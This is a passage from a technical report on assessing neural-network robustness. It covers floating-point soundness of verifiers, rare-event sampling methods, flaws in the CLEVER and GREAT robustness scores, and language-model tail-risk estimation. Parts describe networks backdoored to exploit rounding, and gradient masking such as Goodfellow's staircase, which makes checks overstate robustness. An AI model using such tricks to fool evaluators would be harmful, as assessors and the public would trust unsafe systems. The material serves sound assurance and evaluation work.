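Many verifiers model the network using exact real numbers, but a vehicle's computer rounds the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10<sup>8</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>8</sup> gives 0, while (10<sup>8</sup> − 10<sup>8</sup>) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different scores on two machines.

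In ordinary networks, this should matter only for images where two scores are almost equal, but it does happen. Kaulen and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated the stated property on some hardware but not on other hardware. Earlier competitions had allowed counterexamples to miss the specified limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changed the problem, because one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly found a counterexample just outside the limits. Since 2026, the input has to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the outputs fall short of a violation by no more than 10<sup>−4</sup>, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against a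 tool that claimed a proof.

Someone who builds a network to exploit rounding can cause much larger errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes tests on networks with planted backdoors, hidden behaviour that depends on how the deployed system does arithmetic. Two verification algorithms in the α,β-CROWN framework detected one of the backdoors and correctly reported 0% robust accuracy. Both missed all the other backdoors: one algorithm wrongly reported 97% robust accuracy, and the other wrongly declared 97 images safe and stopped with errors on the remaining three. For a network from an untrusted supplier, a certified accuracy computed in exact arithmetic may therefore not be a lower bound on the deployed network's robust accuracy.

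Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems and had one result marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such results. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the true numbers of errors could be higher.

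Upper bounds are easier to check than lower bounds, because an assessor can confirm an adversarial example by running the stored image on the vehicle's own computer. For a proof, the assessor has to trust the verifier or check the proof with another program. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs in a format that allows this check.

### What a report should state

A robust-accuracy figure should come with counts as well as percentages. A reader can compute both bounds and an exact interval from a statement such as "Of 10,000 images, α,β-CROWN certified 6,520, the network misclassified 3,162 either without an attack or under AutoAttack, and 318 remain undecided." The report also has to state how the evaluators chose the images.

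Comparing two models on the same images requires a paired test. Suppose that, under attack, model A classifies 480 of 1,000 images correctly and model B 460. Their separate intervals of about ±3 points overlap, but the difference may still be statistically significant. The exact McNemar test uses only the images on which the models differ. If only A is correct on 30 images and only B on 10, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time between equally good models. If the counts are 210 and 190, the probability is about 34%, although the difference is still 20 images. The test covers only results under this attack, so it can't show whether A is more robust or the attack just has more trouble finding A's adversarial examples.

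*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on detectors of faked images, follows much of this practice. It gives a 95% interval for each attack success rate, uses exact McNemar tests corrected for multiple comparisons, and counts the model evaluations the attack uses on each image.

The report should state the number of attack steps, restarts and queries, and whether the evaluators took the worst result per image or an average. Two models need the same attack budget for a fair comparison, since extra searching can only lower a score. For a verifier, the report should give the time limit per image and the hardware. It should also list the attack seeds and, for a claim about a training method, give the result for every training seed. For a claim about one deployed model, it should identify the exact weights and numerical precision, state how many other trained networks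 the developers considered, and confirm that they did not use the final test images to choose among them.

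## How is a small probability of misclassification estimated?

In the linear example, a formula gave a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million. Exact formulas are rarely available for neural networks, so evaluators usually add random noise to an image many times and count the errors. When errors are very rare, the count is nearly always zero. Evaluators then need either an enormous number of noisy samples or a method that steers the sampling towards errors. Steering is faster but relies on assumptions that are hard to check.

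### Plain sampling and the 3/n rule

If each draw fails with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all succeed is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that the misclassification probability is at most one in a million takes about three million random draws without a failure. If one of n draws fails, the upper bound rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. Evaluators have to fix n in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep sampling until the result looks good.

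Webb and colleagues ran 5 million draws on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters in roughly an hour. At that speed, three million draws take 36 minutes for one image and 250 days for 10,000 images. Bounding the probability of misclassification at one in a billion would take 25 days per image.

Measuring p takes more draws than bounding it. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* that the number of draws needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/p. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p draws, or 100 million when p is one in a million.

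By the same arithmetic, testing alone can't show that a system meets the aircraft requirement of at most one critical failure in 10<sup>9</sup> hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that using redundant versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and checking that assumption takes just as much testing. Littlewood and Strigini found in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that adding other evidence, such as experience with similar products, still couldn't justify a claim of such high reliability.

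Noise tests on a classifier avoid part of this difficulty. Evaluators choose the noise distribution, a computer can draw millions of noise samples an hour, and the classifier's scores show how close each sample came to causing an error. But real photographs are still slow to collect. If noise almost never causes an error on any of 10,000 independent photographs of signs, then by the 3/n rule it could still cause frequent errors on up to 3 in 10,000 new ones.

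### Testing against a threshold

Often an assessor only needs to know whether p is below a threshold. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for this called PROVERO, which assumes only that the draws are independent. It uses Chernoff bounds, which limit how far the share of failures in a sample is likely to be from the true probability. The user chooses a threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. The tool returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if p is at most θ, and "no" with at least that probability if p is above θ + η.

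PROVERO reduces the number of draws by first testing whether the misclassification probability p is far from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a margin of 0.001 and an error probability of 1%, estimating p directly takes 55 million draws. If p is 0.3, a small sample can show that it exceeds 0.25, and the tool reports that p is above the threshold after 4,246 draws. Any of these early tests could be wrong, so the tool divides the 1% error probability among them.

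The saving is much smaller when errors are rare. In most of their experiments, Baluta and colleagues set both θ and η to 0.001, so a yes rules out values of p above 0.002 but not those between 0.001 and 0.002. By their formulas, a yes takes more than 100,000 draws at these settings, and would take more than 100 million if both were set to one in a million. The 3/n rule needs far fewer draws when no failure turns up, but PROVERO also limits the chance of rejecting a network that meets the threshold.

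### Multi-level splitting, step by step

Plain sampling records only whether each sampled input is misclassified. Webb and colleagues also use the classifier's scores. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones.

For the sign classifier, s is again the highest score of any other label minus the score of "stop", so it reaches zero at an error. The algorithm works as follows:

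1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the image from the noise distribution and compute s for each.
2. Set a threshold L<sub>1</sub> that 10% of the copies reach.
3. Discard the other 90%, and refill the set to 10,000 by duplicating survivors at random.
4. Move each copy with a Markov chain, a series of small random changes, so that the duplicates separate. The chain rejects any change that takes s below the threshold. It also rejects some changes towards less likely noise, so that the copies end up distributed like random noise that happens to reach the threshold.
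5. Set a higher threshold that 10% of the new copies reach, and repeat until the threshold is zero.

With L<sub>0</sub> = −∞ and the last threshold L<sub>K</sub> = 0, the failure probability is the product of the conditional probabilities:

$$\Pr[s\ge 0] = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr[s\ge L_k \mid s\ge L_{k-1}].$$

Suppose the thresholds are −8.1, −6.0, −4.3, −2.8, −1.3 and 0, and at each level 10% of the copies reach the threshold. The estimate is then 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. At the last level, about 1,000 of the 10,000 copies are misclassified, although no single draw had to be a one-in-a-million event.

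At this probability, splitting reduces the computation only modestly. With 1,000 chain steps per copy, as Webb and colleagues used, the five rounds of moves between thresholds take 50 million network evaluations. If the chains work perfectly, the standard error is about 7%, and plain sampling would need about 185 million draws to match it. At 10<sup>-12</sup>, splitting needs six more levels and a little over twice the work, while plain sampling needs a million times as many draws. However, errors in the levels multiply. If poor mixing made every estimated factor 0.11 instead of 0.10, the six-level estimate would be 77% too high.

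The true probability may also be zero. In that case, the thresholds keep rising without ever reaching zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the algorithm when the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. There may still be misclassified inputs that the algorithm did not find. When it does find one, it returns that input along with the estimate.

### How splitting compared with formal verification

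Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification shows that 172 of the 500 properties specified for this network can be violated and the other 328 can't. Splitting found a violation of each of the 172 and reported a probability of zero for the rest. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed eight of the rarest violations. It also took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took about three seconds.

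This is a strong result, but the network has only six inputs, which makes errors harder to miss. For image classifiers, the estimates matched plain sampling wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to work. The estimates for rarer errors had no independent answer to be compared with. The network for CIFAR-10 photographs also needed more chain steps than the one for handwritten digits, which has about a quarter as many inputs.

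### Fewer copies and better moves

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses fewer copies, often just two. At each step, its "last particle" algorithm removes the copy with the lower score, duplicates the other, and moves the duplicate with a Markov chain that must stay above the removed copy's score. With two copies, each step lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by 1/2 on average, so the number of steps grows with log(1/p), not with 1/p.

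Two copies give a very noisy estimate, but the algorithm only has to decide whether p is below a threshold. To test against 10<sup>-10</sup> with a 1% error probability, it runs for at most 64 steps and certifies the image if it finds no misclassification in that time. With 40 moves per step, this takes about 2,600 evaluations of the network. Plain sampling would need 46 billion draws without a misclassification to support the same claim.

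The 1% is valid only if each moved duplicate is as good as a fresh draw from the noise above the threshold. Tit and colleagues prove that this becomes true as the number of moves grows, but 40 moves may be too few. They tested 225 combinations of network and property from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, with a probability threshold of 10<sup>-50</sup>. The algorithm certified all 107 cases that a formal verifier certified, but also nine that the verifier rejected. They attribute the nine to a probability threshold that was still too high, which would mean that the violations had a probability below 10<sup>-50</sup>. This is hard to accept because the networks have only five inputs. Under uniform noise, a five-dimensional cube with that probability would have sides one ten-billionth as long as the allowed range, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can usually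 resolve. A thin region could be longer in some directions, but it seems more likely that the chains missed some larger regions.

The chains in both methods propose changes without any information about which direction leads to errors. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients to guide the proposals. Zhao identifies the technique as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves each copy like a ball rolling over a landscape, so it can travel far in one move and still land somewhere plausible. The method would lose much of this advantage on a network that masks its gradients.

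### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution that makes errors common, and corrects for the change by weighting each error. The weight is the error's density under the original noise divided by its density under the new noise. In the linear example, we can centre the noise on the nearest point of the decision boundary. About half of the draws are then errors, and about 570 draws give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with about 350 million for plain sampling.

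The method gives a badly wrong estimate if there is a second region of errors. Suppose another boundary lies 0.5 away on the opposite side of the image, which doubles the true failure probability. Draws centred on the first boundary reach the second about once in 10<sup>23</sup> tries, so in practice every run gives half the true value, with a small apparent error. Bai and colleagues point out that a draw that did land in a neglected region would ruin the estimate because its weight would be huge.

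One method is to find every important region by exact optimisation and sample around each one. This becomes difficult even for small image classifiers. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies the method to a handwritten-digit network with two layers of 20 neurons and reports a "huge" number of points to cover.

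### Proving a bound without sampling

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, avoid sampling altogether by reusing the linear bounds that verifiers compute. Suppose a verifier has shown that the correct label's lead over another label is at least A·δ + m for every allowed perturbation δ, where A is a list of weights and m a constant. Noise can reverse the lead only if A·δ ≤ −m. If the noise on each of the 3,072 numbers is independent, has mean zero and stays between −γ and γ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

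$$\Pr[\text{lead} \le 0] \le \Pr[A\cdot\delta \le -m] \le \exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\gamma^2\|A\|_2^2}\right).$$

When there are several other labels, the bound on the probability of misclassification is the sum of the bounds for each one. For unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, the sum must also include the probability that the perturbed input falls outside the perturbation set, because the linear bound is valid only inside it.

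If all 3,072 weights have the same size w, the worst perturbation lowers the lead by 3,072γw. An m of at least 238γw is enough to keep the failure probability below one in 10,000. For a fixed linear bound, the probabilistic claim therefore allows a radius about 13 times as large. Weng and colleagues report much smaller gains, at most 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. This is probably because the linear bound has to hold over the whole perturbation set and loosens as the set grows.

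"Confidence level" is a misleading name for the 99.99% in these results. The figure is the proved minimum share of noisy copies that keep the right label, not how certain the proof is, so up to one in 10,000 copies may still be misclassified.

### Rare outputs of language models

Similar methods now exist for language models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a small model outputs a particular token (a word or part of a word) next when given random tokens as input. The target tokens had probabilities between 10<sup>-9</sup> and 10<sup>-5</sup>. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs, and limited each estimator to 65,536 model calls.

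Two of the estimators use importance sampling, which samples more heavily from input tokens that raise the target's score. Another, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the model's internal activations on random inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part as if the two were independent. This turns n inputs into n<sup>2</sup> artificial samples. Importance sampling gave better estimates, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD that don't search for inputs, because a search can be hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but the output's probability would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

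That ranking depends on the scoring. Many estimates were exactly zero, which made the loss undefined, so Wu and Hilton rescaled each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used a loss that stays finite at zero and added a splitting method that moves through the model's activations instead of its inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for more, QLD beat splitting because QLD tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer mistake in an assurance case, but a tendency to overestimate on three small models does not establish an upper bound on the true probability.

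Even the reference values are uncertain. At a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup>, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, for a relative standard error of about 48%. Splitting in activation space may also find activations that do not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Two other papers study conditions closer to ordinary use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer when it is sampled repeatedly on a fixed prompt. The method alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model, and reweights the answers to correct for the change. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a bad output for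 each query in a small test set, then extrapolates to the highest such probability among the far more numerous queries of a real deployment. The forecast requires future queries to resemble the test queries, so it doesn't cover users who start searching for harmful outputs.

### Which results are guarantees?

Certification needs an upper bound on the probability that holds for the number of draws made. In *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, a review of methods for critical industrial systems, Bousquet (2024) argues that a guarantee that the estimate converges to the true probability as draws increase is too weak for certification authorities. He would ideally like the upper bound to be of the same order of magnitude as the true probability.

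| Method | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, PROVERO | Upper bound at a stated confidence | Independent draws |
| PROVEN | Proved upper bound | Correct linear bounds |
| Last particle | Upper bound at a stated confidence, in the limit of many moves | Chain moves are sufficient |
| Multi-level splitting | Estimate | Chains reach all important regions |
| Importance sampling | Estimate | New distribution covers all important regions |
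| QLD, splitting in activation space | Estimate | Model of the activations is accurate |

All of these results also assume the stated noise or input distribution.

An importance sampling estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true failure probability at most 5% of the time. This supports a lower bound on the failure probability, but a safety claim needs an upper bound.

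### Regions that the chains miss

Splitting can miss a region of errors if the images around it have low scores. Suppose two kinds of noise make the classifier misclassify a stop sign. One kind raises s gradually and has a probability of 10<sup>-9</sup>. The other has a probability of 10<sup>-6</sup>, but s stays low until just before the error. The first 10,000 copies are unlikely to include any in the second region, and the early thresholds discard the copies near it. Later chains can't cross the low-scoring images in between. The algorithm's estimate is about 10<sup>-9</sup>, which is a thousand times too low.

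Repeating the run may not expose the mistake, since every run can miss the same region. Tit and colleagues got the same ACAS Xu decisions in all ten of their runs, including the nine that the verifier contradicted. Starting some chains from errors that an attack has found can reveal regions that the thresholds missed.

### A distribution chosen for convenience

The most serious problem, even for the methods with guarantees, is unrealistic noise. Evaluators mostly use independent uniform or Gaussian noise because it is easy to sample and analyse, but rain and dirt change neighbouring pixels together. This concentrates the disturbance in fewer patterns, some of which may move the image towards misclassification.

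The linear example shows how much this can matter. Independent noise with σ = 0.1 spreads its variance evenly over 3,072 directions, so about 0.03% of it lies along the line to the decision boundary, and the failure probability is about 3 in 10 million. Suppose real noise has the same total variance but puts 1% of it along that line. Its standard deviation in that direction is then 0.55, and the failure probability is

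$$\Phi(-0.5/0.55) \approx 0.18.$$

The classifier now fails on nearly one draw in five. Taking more draws from the independent noise model would only have made the wrong estimate more precise. The same problem undermines extremely small estimates. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set the minimum probability at e<sup>−250</sup>, or about 10<sup>-109</sup>, which is far smaller than any realistic doubt about the noise model.

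Evaluators can use more realistic disturbances, and Zhao lists two estimators for changes such as rotation and translation. Evaluators can also replay real disturbances recorded by the vehicle's camera, but then the number of recordings limits how small a probability they can claim. With 30,000 independent recordings of rain and no misreadings, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a misreading is one in 10,000, however many times the evaluators replay each recording.

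## Why do robustness scores such as CLEVER overstate robustness?

A security claim needs a lower bound on r(x), the distance from an image to the nearest error, but verifiers often run out of time before they can prove one for a large network. Some evaluators therefore use a robustness score, an estimate of the smallest harmful perturbation that doesn't require running an attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed one such score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), for networks of any size. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library for testing models, includes it as a standard metric. CLEVER uses random sampling to estimate how steeply a network's outputs change near an image, so it overstates robustness when the samples miss the steepest places.

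### How CLEVER works

Let m(x) be the sign classifier's lead for "stop" over "speed limit 50", meaning the difference between the two raw scores. The classifier can't misread the sign as "speed limit 50" until the lead falls to zero. If the lead changes by at most L per unit of distance, that takes a perturbation of at least m(x)/L. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of the lead, and it equals the largest gradient norm in the region:

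$$r(x) \ge \min\left(\frac{m(x)}{L},\,R\right), \qquad L = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le R}\|\nabla m(x')\|_*.$$

Here r(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input misread as this label, and R is the radius of the ball over which L is calculated. The starred gradient norm is the L<sub>2</sub> norm for L<sub>2</sub> perturbations and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components for L<sub>∞</sub> perturbations. If the lead is 3 and L is 6, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can cause this misreading.

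The inequality is a proved bound, but only if L is correct. CLEVER estimates L in these steps:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball around the image and compute the gradient norm at each.
2. Keep only the largest of the 1,024 norms.
3. Repeat until there are 500 such maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point as the estimate of L.
5. Divide the lead by the estimate, and cap the result at R, which was 5 in the experiments.

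For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, the score is the lowest result over all the other labels.

The fit in step 4 is supposed to correct for steep places that the samples missed. A theorem about extreme values states that if the maxima of ever larger samples settle into a stable shape after rescaling, the shape belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family is the one with a finite upper end:

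$$G(y) = \exp\left\{-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right\} \quad \text{for } y<a.$$

The fitted end-point a can be higher than any sampled gradient norm. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a statistical test, which failed to reject it for at least 93% of images on every network. But the test covers only the shape of the sampled maxima, so it can't detect a steep region that no sample reached.

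CLEVER also estimates L from images that are far more distorted than an attacker needs. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Of 512,000 points drawn uniformly from a ball of L<sub>2</sub> radius 5, even the closest to the centre is typically about 4.98 away. On an ordinary convolutional network for CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack found errors at an average distance of about 0.2. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating a Lipschitz constant from random samples gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, whatever the function.

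### How often did the score exceed a successful attack?

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on 11 networks. If an attack succeeds at a distance below the score, the score is not a valid lower bound. The table shows how often the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded below the score under the L<sub>2</sub> norm, for three networks trained on ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs.

| Network | Target: least likely label | Target: random label | Target: runner-up label |
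|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

These are minimum error rates, because the nearest misclassified input may be closer than the one the attack found. Weng and colleagues note that the score exceeded the attack distance by only a fairly small amount on Inception-v3. Under the L<sub>∞</sub> norm, the score never exceeded the attack distance on these networks, but the attack distances were several times larger than the scores, so the attacks were less likely to reveal an overstated score.

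On some smaller networks, even the average score was too high. One network for handwritten digits used a bounded ReLU, which caps the output of each neuron. With the least likely label as the target, the cap raised the average score from 1.26 to 3.31, while the average attack distance fell slightly, from 2.38 to 2.35. The cap more likely distorted the estimate than made the network more robust, although Weng and colleagues interpret the higher score as a sign that the defence works. A neuron at its cap has a gradient of zero, so the slope would be misleadingly gentle at many sampled points. Their finding that taking more samples improved the estimate for this network fits this explanation.

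### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed how to make the score fail completely. He placed a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}.$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, so with c = 255 the function rounds each number in the image up to a multiple of 1/255. Ordinary image files contain only such multiples, so the network's output is unchanged for every stored image, including stored adversarial examples. But the function is constant between its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. The estimate of L is then zero, and the score takes its maximum value, R.

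CLEVER applies only to functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a function with jumps has none. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets CLEVER's condition, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them.

The ramps have to be very narrow, because a sample avoids them only if all 3,072 of its numbers do. For a 99% chance that all 512,000 sampled gradients are zero, the ramps can take up at most about 6 parts in 10<sup>12</sup> of each step. The ramp version overcomes the objection in theory, but in 32-bit arithmetic a ramp that narrow is nearly always indistinguishable from a jump, so on most computers it would behave like the original staircase.

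Goodfellow also argued that no program strictly meets the Lipschitz condition unless its output is constant, because computers round every result, which makes outputs change in jumps. In practice, rounding can remove a gradient even when no one has added a staircase function. For example, a sigmoid neuron squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 18 gives an output of exactly 1 and a computed gradient of exactly 0. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a high CLEVER score whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

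These are all examples of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become too small, noisy or misleading to be useful, but its adversarial examples remain. Masking can be deliberate or accidental. It also defeats attacks such as PGD, so a high CLEVER score and a failed PGD attack may have the same cause. The two results shouldn't be counted as independent evidence in an assurance case.

### What the reply repairs

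*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) responds that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such a designer can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the staircase when computing the network's output but treats the staircase's output as equal to its input when computing the gradient. CLEVER can then measure the slopes of the network behind the staircase.

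A test of BPDA used a 121-layer ImageNet network and two transformations that mask gradients, JPEG compression and a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour. With BPDA, the average scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the network alone, so neither transformation made the network look more robust. BPDA therefore solves the problem in the staircase example if the evaluator knows that the staircase is there.

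However, the repaired score describes only the network behind the transformation. The 3-bit reduction sets the lower bits to zero, so a colour value of 32 stays at 32 but 31 becomes 0. An attacker who lowers the value by 1 can therefore change the network's input by 32. BPDA does not account for this amplification, so the score can still be too high for the whole system.

On the GitHub page for *CLEVER*, the developers call Goodfellow's comments "inappropriate and not applicable" and reject his argument about digital computers. They are partly right. Their software calculates gradients from each layer's formula rather than from differences between rounded outputs, so ordinary rounding doesn't make every gradient zero. But the sigmoid example still holds, because the formula also gives zero once the output has rounded to 1. Weng and colleagues avoid this problem at the final layer by using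 raw scores, but it can still occur in earlier layers. They claim that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails", but the evaluator has no general way to detect such a failure.

CLEVER also has a second-order version for smooth networks. It uses the exact gradient at the original image and an estimate of the largest curvature nearby. That estimate comes from random samples, so the second-order score, like the first-order score, depends on a sampled maximum.

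### Why an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound

CLEVER can be too high even without gradient masking. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) calculated L exactly for small networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, and compared the results of several methods with these values. The third column below converts each error in L into the error in the resulting radius.

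| Method | Error in L | Implied error in radius | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | 72% too large | 0.33 s |
| CLEVER | −37% | 59% too large | 20.6 s |
| LipLP (proved upper bound) | +39% | 28% too small | 0.23 s |
| FastLip (proved upper bound) | +63% | 39% too small | 0.002 s |
| LipSDP (proved upper bound) | +114% | 53% too small | 20.6 s |

The extreme-value fit recovered only 5 of the 42 percentage points that plain sampling missed. A radius 59% too large may still fall short of the nearest error, because the Lipschitz argument is itself cautious, but nothing proves that the extra distance is safe. On a second set of networks, trained on synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate of L was 28% too high, which errs on the safe side by making the radius too small. An evaluator can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low without calculating L by another method.

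Goodfellow writes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." More samples don't change this. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that a Lipschitz constant is a maximum over the whole space, so samples can't give an upper bound on it unless they cover every point. They can support only a lower confidence bound. Dividing the lead by an underestimate of L makes the radius too large.

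A region that many samples miss is probably small, by the 3/n rule, but it can still contain the steepest slope. If the steepest slopes occupy one ten-millionth of the ball, a set of 512,000 samples has a 95% chance of missing them.

The proved bounds in the table, by contrast, can put L so high that the resulting radius is too small to be useful. Apart from rounding errors and bugs, they never put L too low, so the radius is never too large. The simplest bound multiplies together the largest amplification each layer can cause. If each of 16 layers can double a difference, this bound on L is 65,536, even if no input triggers all the doublings at once. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, tightened such bounds, partly by tracking neurons whose output is zero, and obtained proved radii for the large image networks AlexNet and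 VGG-16. Jordan and Dimakis proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can always approximate L well for the L<sub>1</sub> and L<sub>∞</sub> norms.

### Do later scores avoid the problem?

GREAT Score, which shares a co-author with CLEVER, comes with a much stronger claim. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, acknowledge that CLEVER's result is not a certified radius but describe their own as one. Their method generates artificial images with known labels and calculates, for each one,

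$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\,\cdot\,\max\{\text{confidence in the correct label} - \text{highest other confidence},\,0\}.$$

The score is the average over the images. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it directly.

The formula can't give a lower bound on the distance to the nearest error for every classifier. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by a very large number doesn't change which score is highest for any image, so the distance to the nearest error stays the same. But it raises the classifier's confidence in its answers to nearly 1, and the formula then gives about 1.25 for every correctly classified image. The formula would be valid if the confidences were averages over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, but those averages define a different classifier.

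Li and colleagues report that the score stayed below the attack distance on 20 generated images and, on average, for 17 CIFAR-10 models, but they selected only models with some robust accuracy. An ordinary network would have been a harder test, because it can be confident and still have errors at a distance of 0.2. Li and colleagues also rescale the outputs so that the ranking of models agrees better with attack results. This raised one model's score from 0.112 to 0.909, but rescaling doesn't change the distance to the nearest error.

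In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) apply the same formula to each category separately and still use the word "certified". They choose the adjustment using accuracy on unaltered images, which removes the need for attacks but doesn't fix the flaw in the formula. Before the adjustment, one model with 74.5% robust accuracy on RobustBench scores 0.111, and another with 72.9% scores 0.488. Their error margin of 0.069 per category covers only the choice of images, not the difference between the formula's result and the true distance.

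Two scores from 2025 don't give a radius. *RDI* (2025) measures how tightly a network groups the images it assigns to the same category and how far apart the groups are. It takes about a thirtieth of the time of a PGD evaluation, and the paper justifies it by its correlation with attack success rates. If those attacks missed errors, RDI was compared with rates that understate how vulnerable the networks are. *NCCR* (Pu, Song and Wang, 2025) measures how much the outputs of selected neurons change when the input changes, which is an indicator of robustness and not a bound.

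GREAT Score, GF-Score and RDI also have a more basic limitation, because they use only the network's outputs on unperturbed images. Two networks with identical outputs on those images would get the same score, even if one had an adversarial example next to every image and the other had none nearby. The scores can still help evaluators decide where to look first. For example, "cat" is the lowest-scoring category for 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models in Shah and colleagues' results, so an evaluator with limited time might start by attacking images of cats.

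## When does behaviour under random noise prove anything about the worst case?

CLEVER fails because random samples can't give an upper bound on a maximum. Noise tests can still prove some things about the worst case. A high error rate under noise can refute a claim of worst-case robustness, though usually for the noisy images and not for the original. A low error rate proves nothing about an ordinary network's worst case, but it can prove a certified radius for a different classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of its input.

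### What errors under noise can refute

If a noisy copy of an image falls inside the perturbation set and the classifier misclassifies it, that copy is an adversarial example and the worst-case claim for the image is false. Gaussian noise rarely produces such a counterexample, because its typical length (about 5.5 in the linear example) is far greater than the radius in most L<sub>2</sub> claims.

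Ford and colleagues infer nearby errors from these distant ones with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let E be the set of images that the classifier misreads, μ the probability that a noisy copy x + ε lands in E, and d the L<sub>2</sub> distance from a noisy copy to the nearest point of E. If μ is below one half, then for any distance t,

$$\Pr[d(x+\varepsilon, E)\le t] \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

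This holds for any network because a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest noisy copies near it of any set with probability μ. The right-hand side reaches one half at t = −σΦ<sup>−1</sup>(μ), so at least half of the noisy copies have an error within that distance. For an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.33σ, or 0.23 at σ = 0.1. For an error rate of one in a million, it is 4.75σ, or 0.48 at the same σ.

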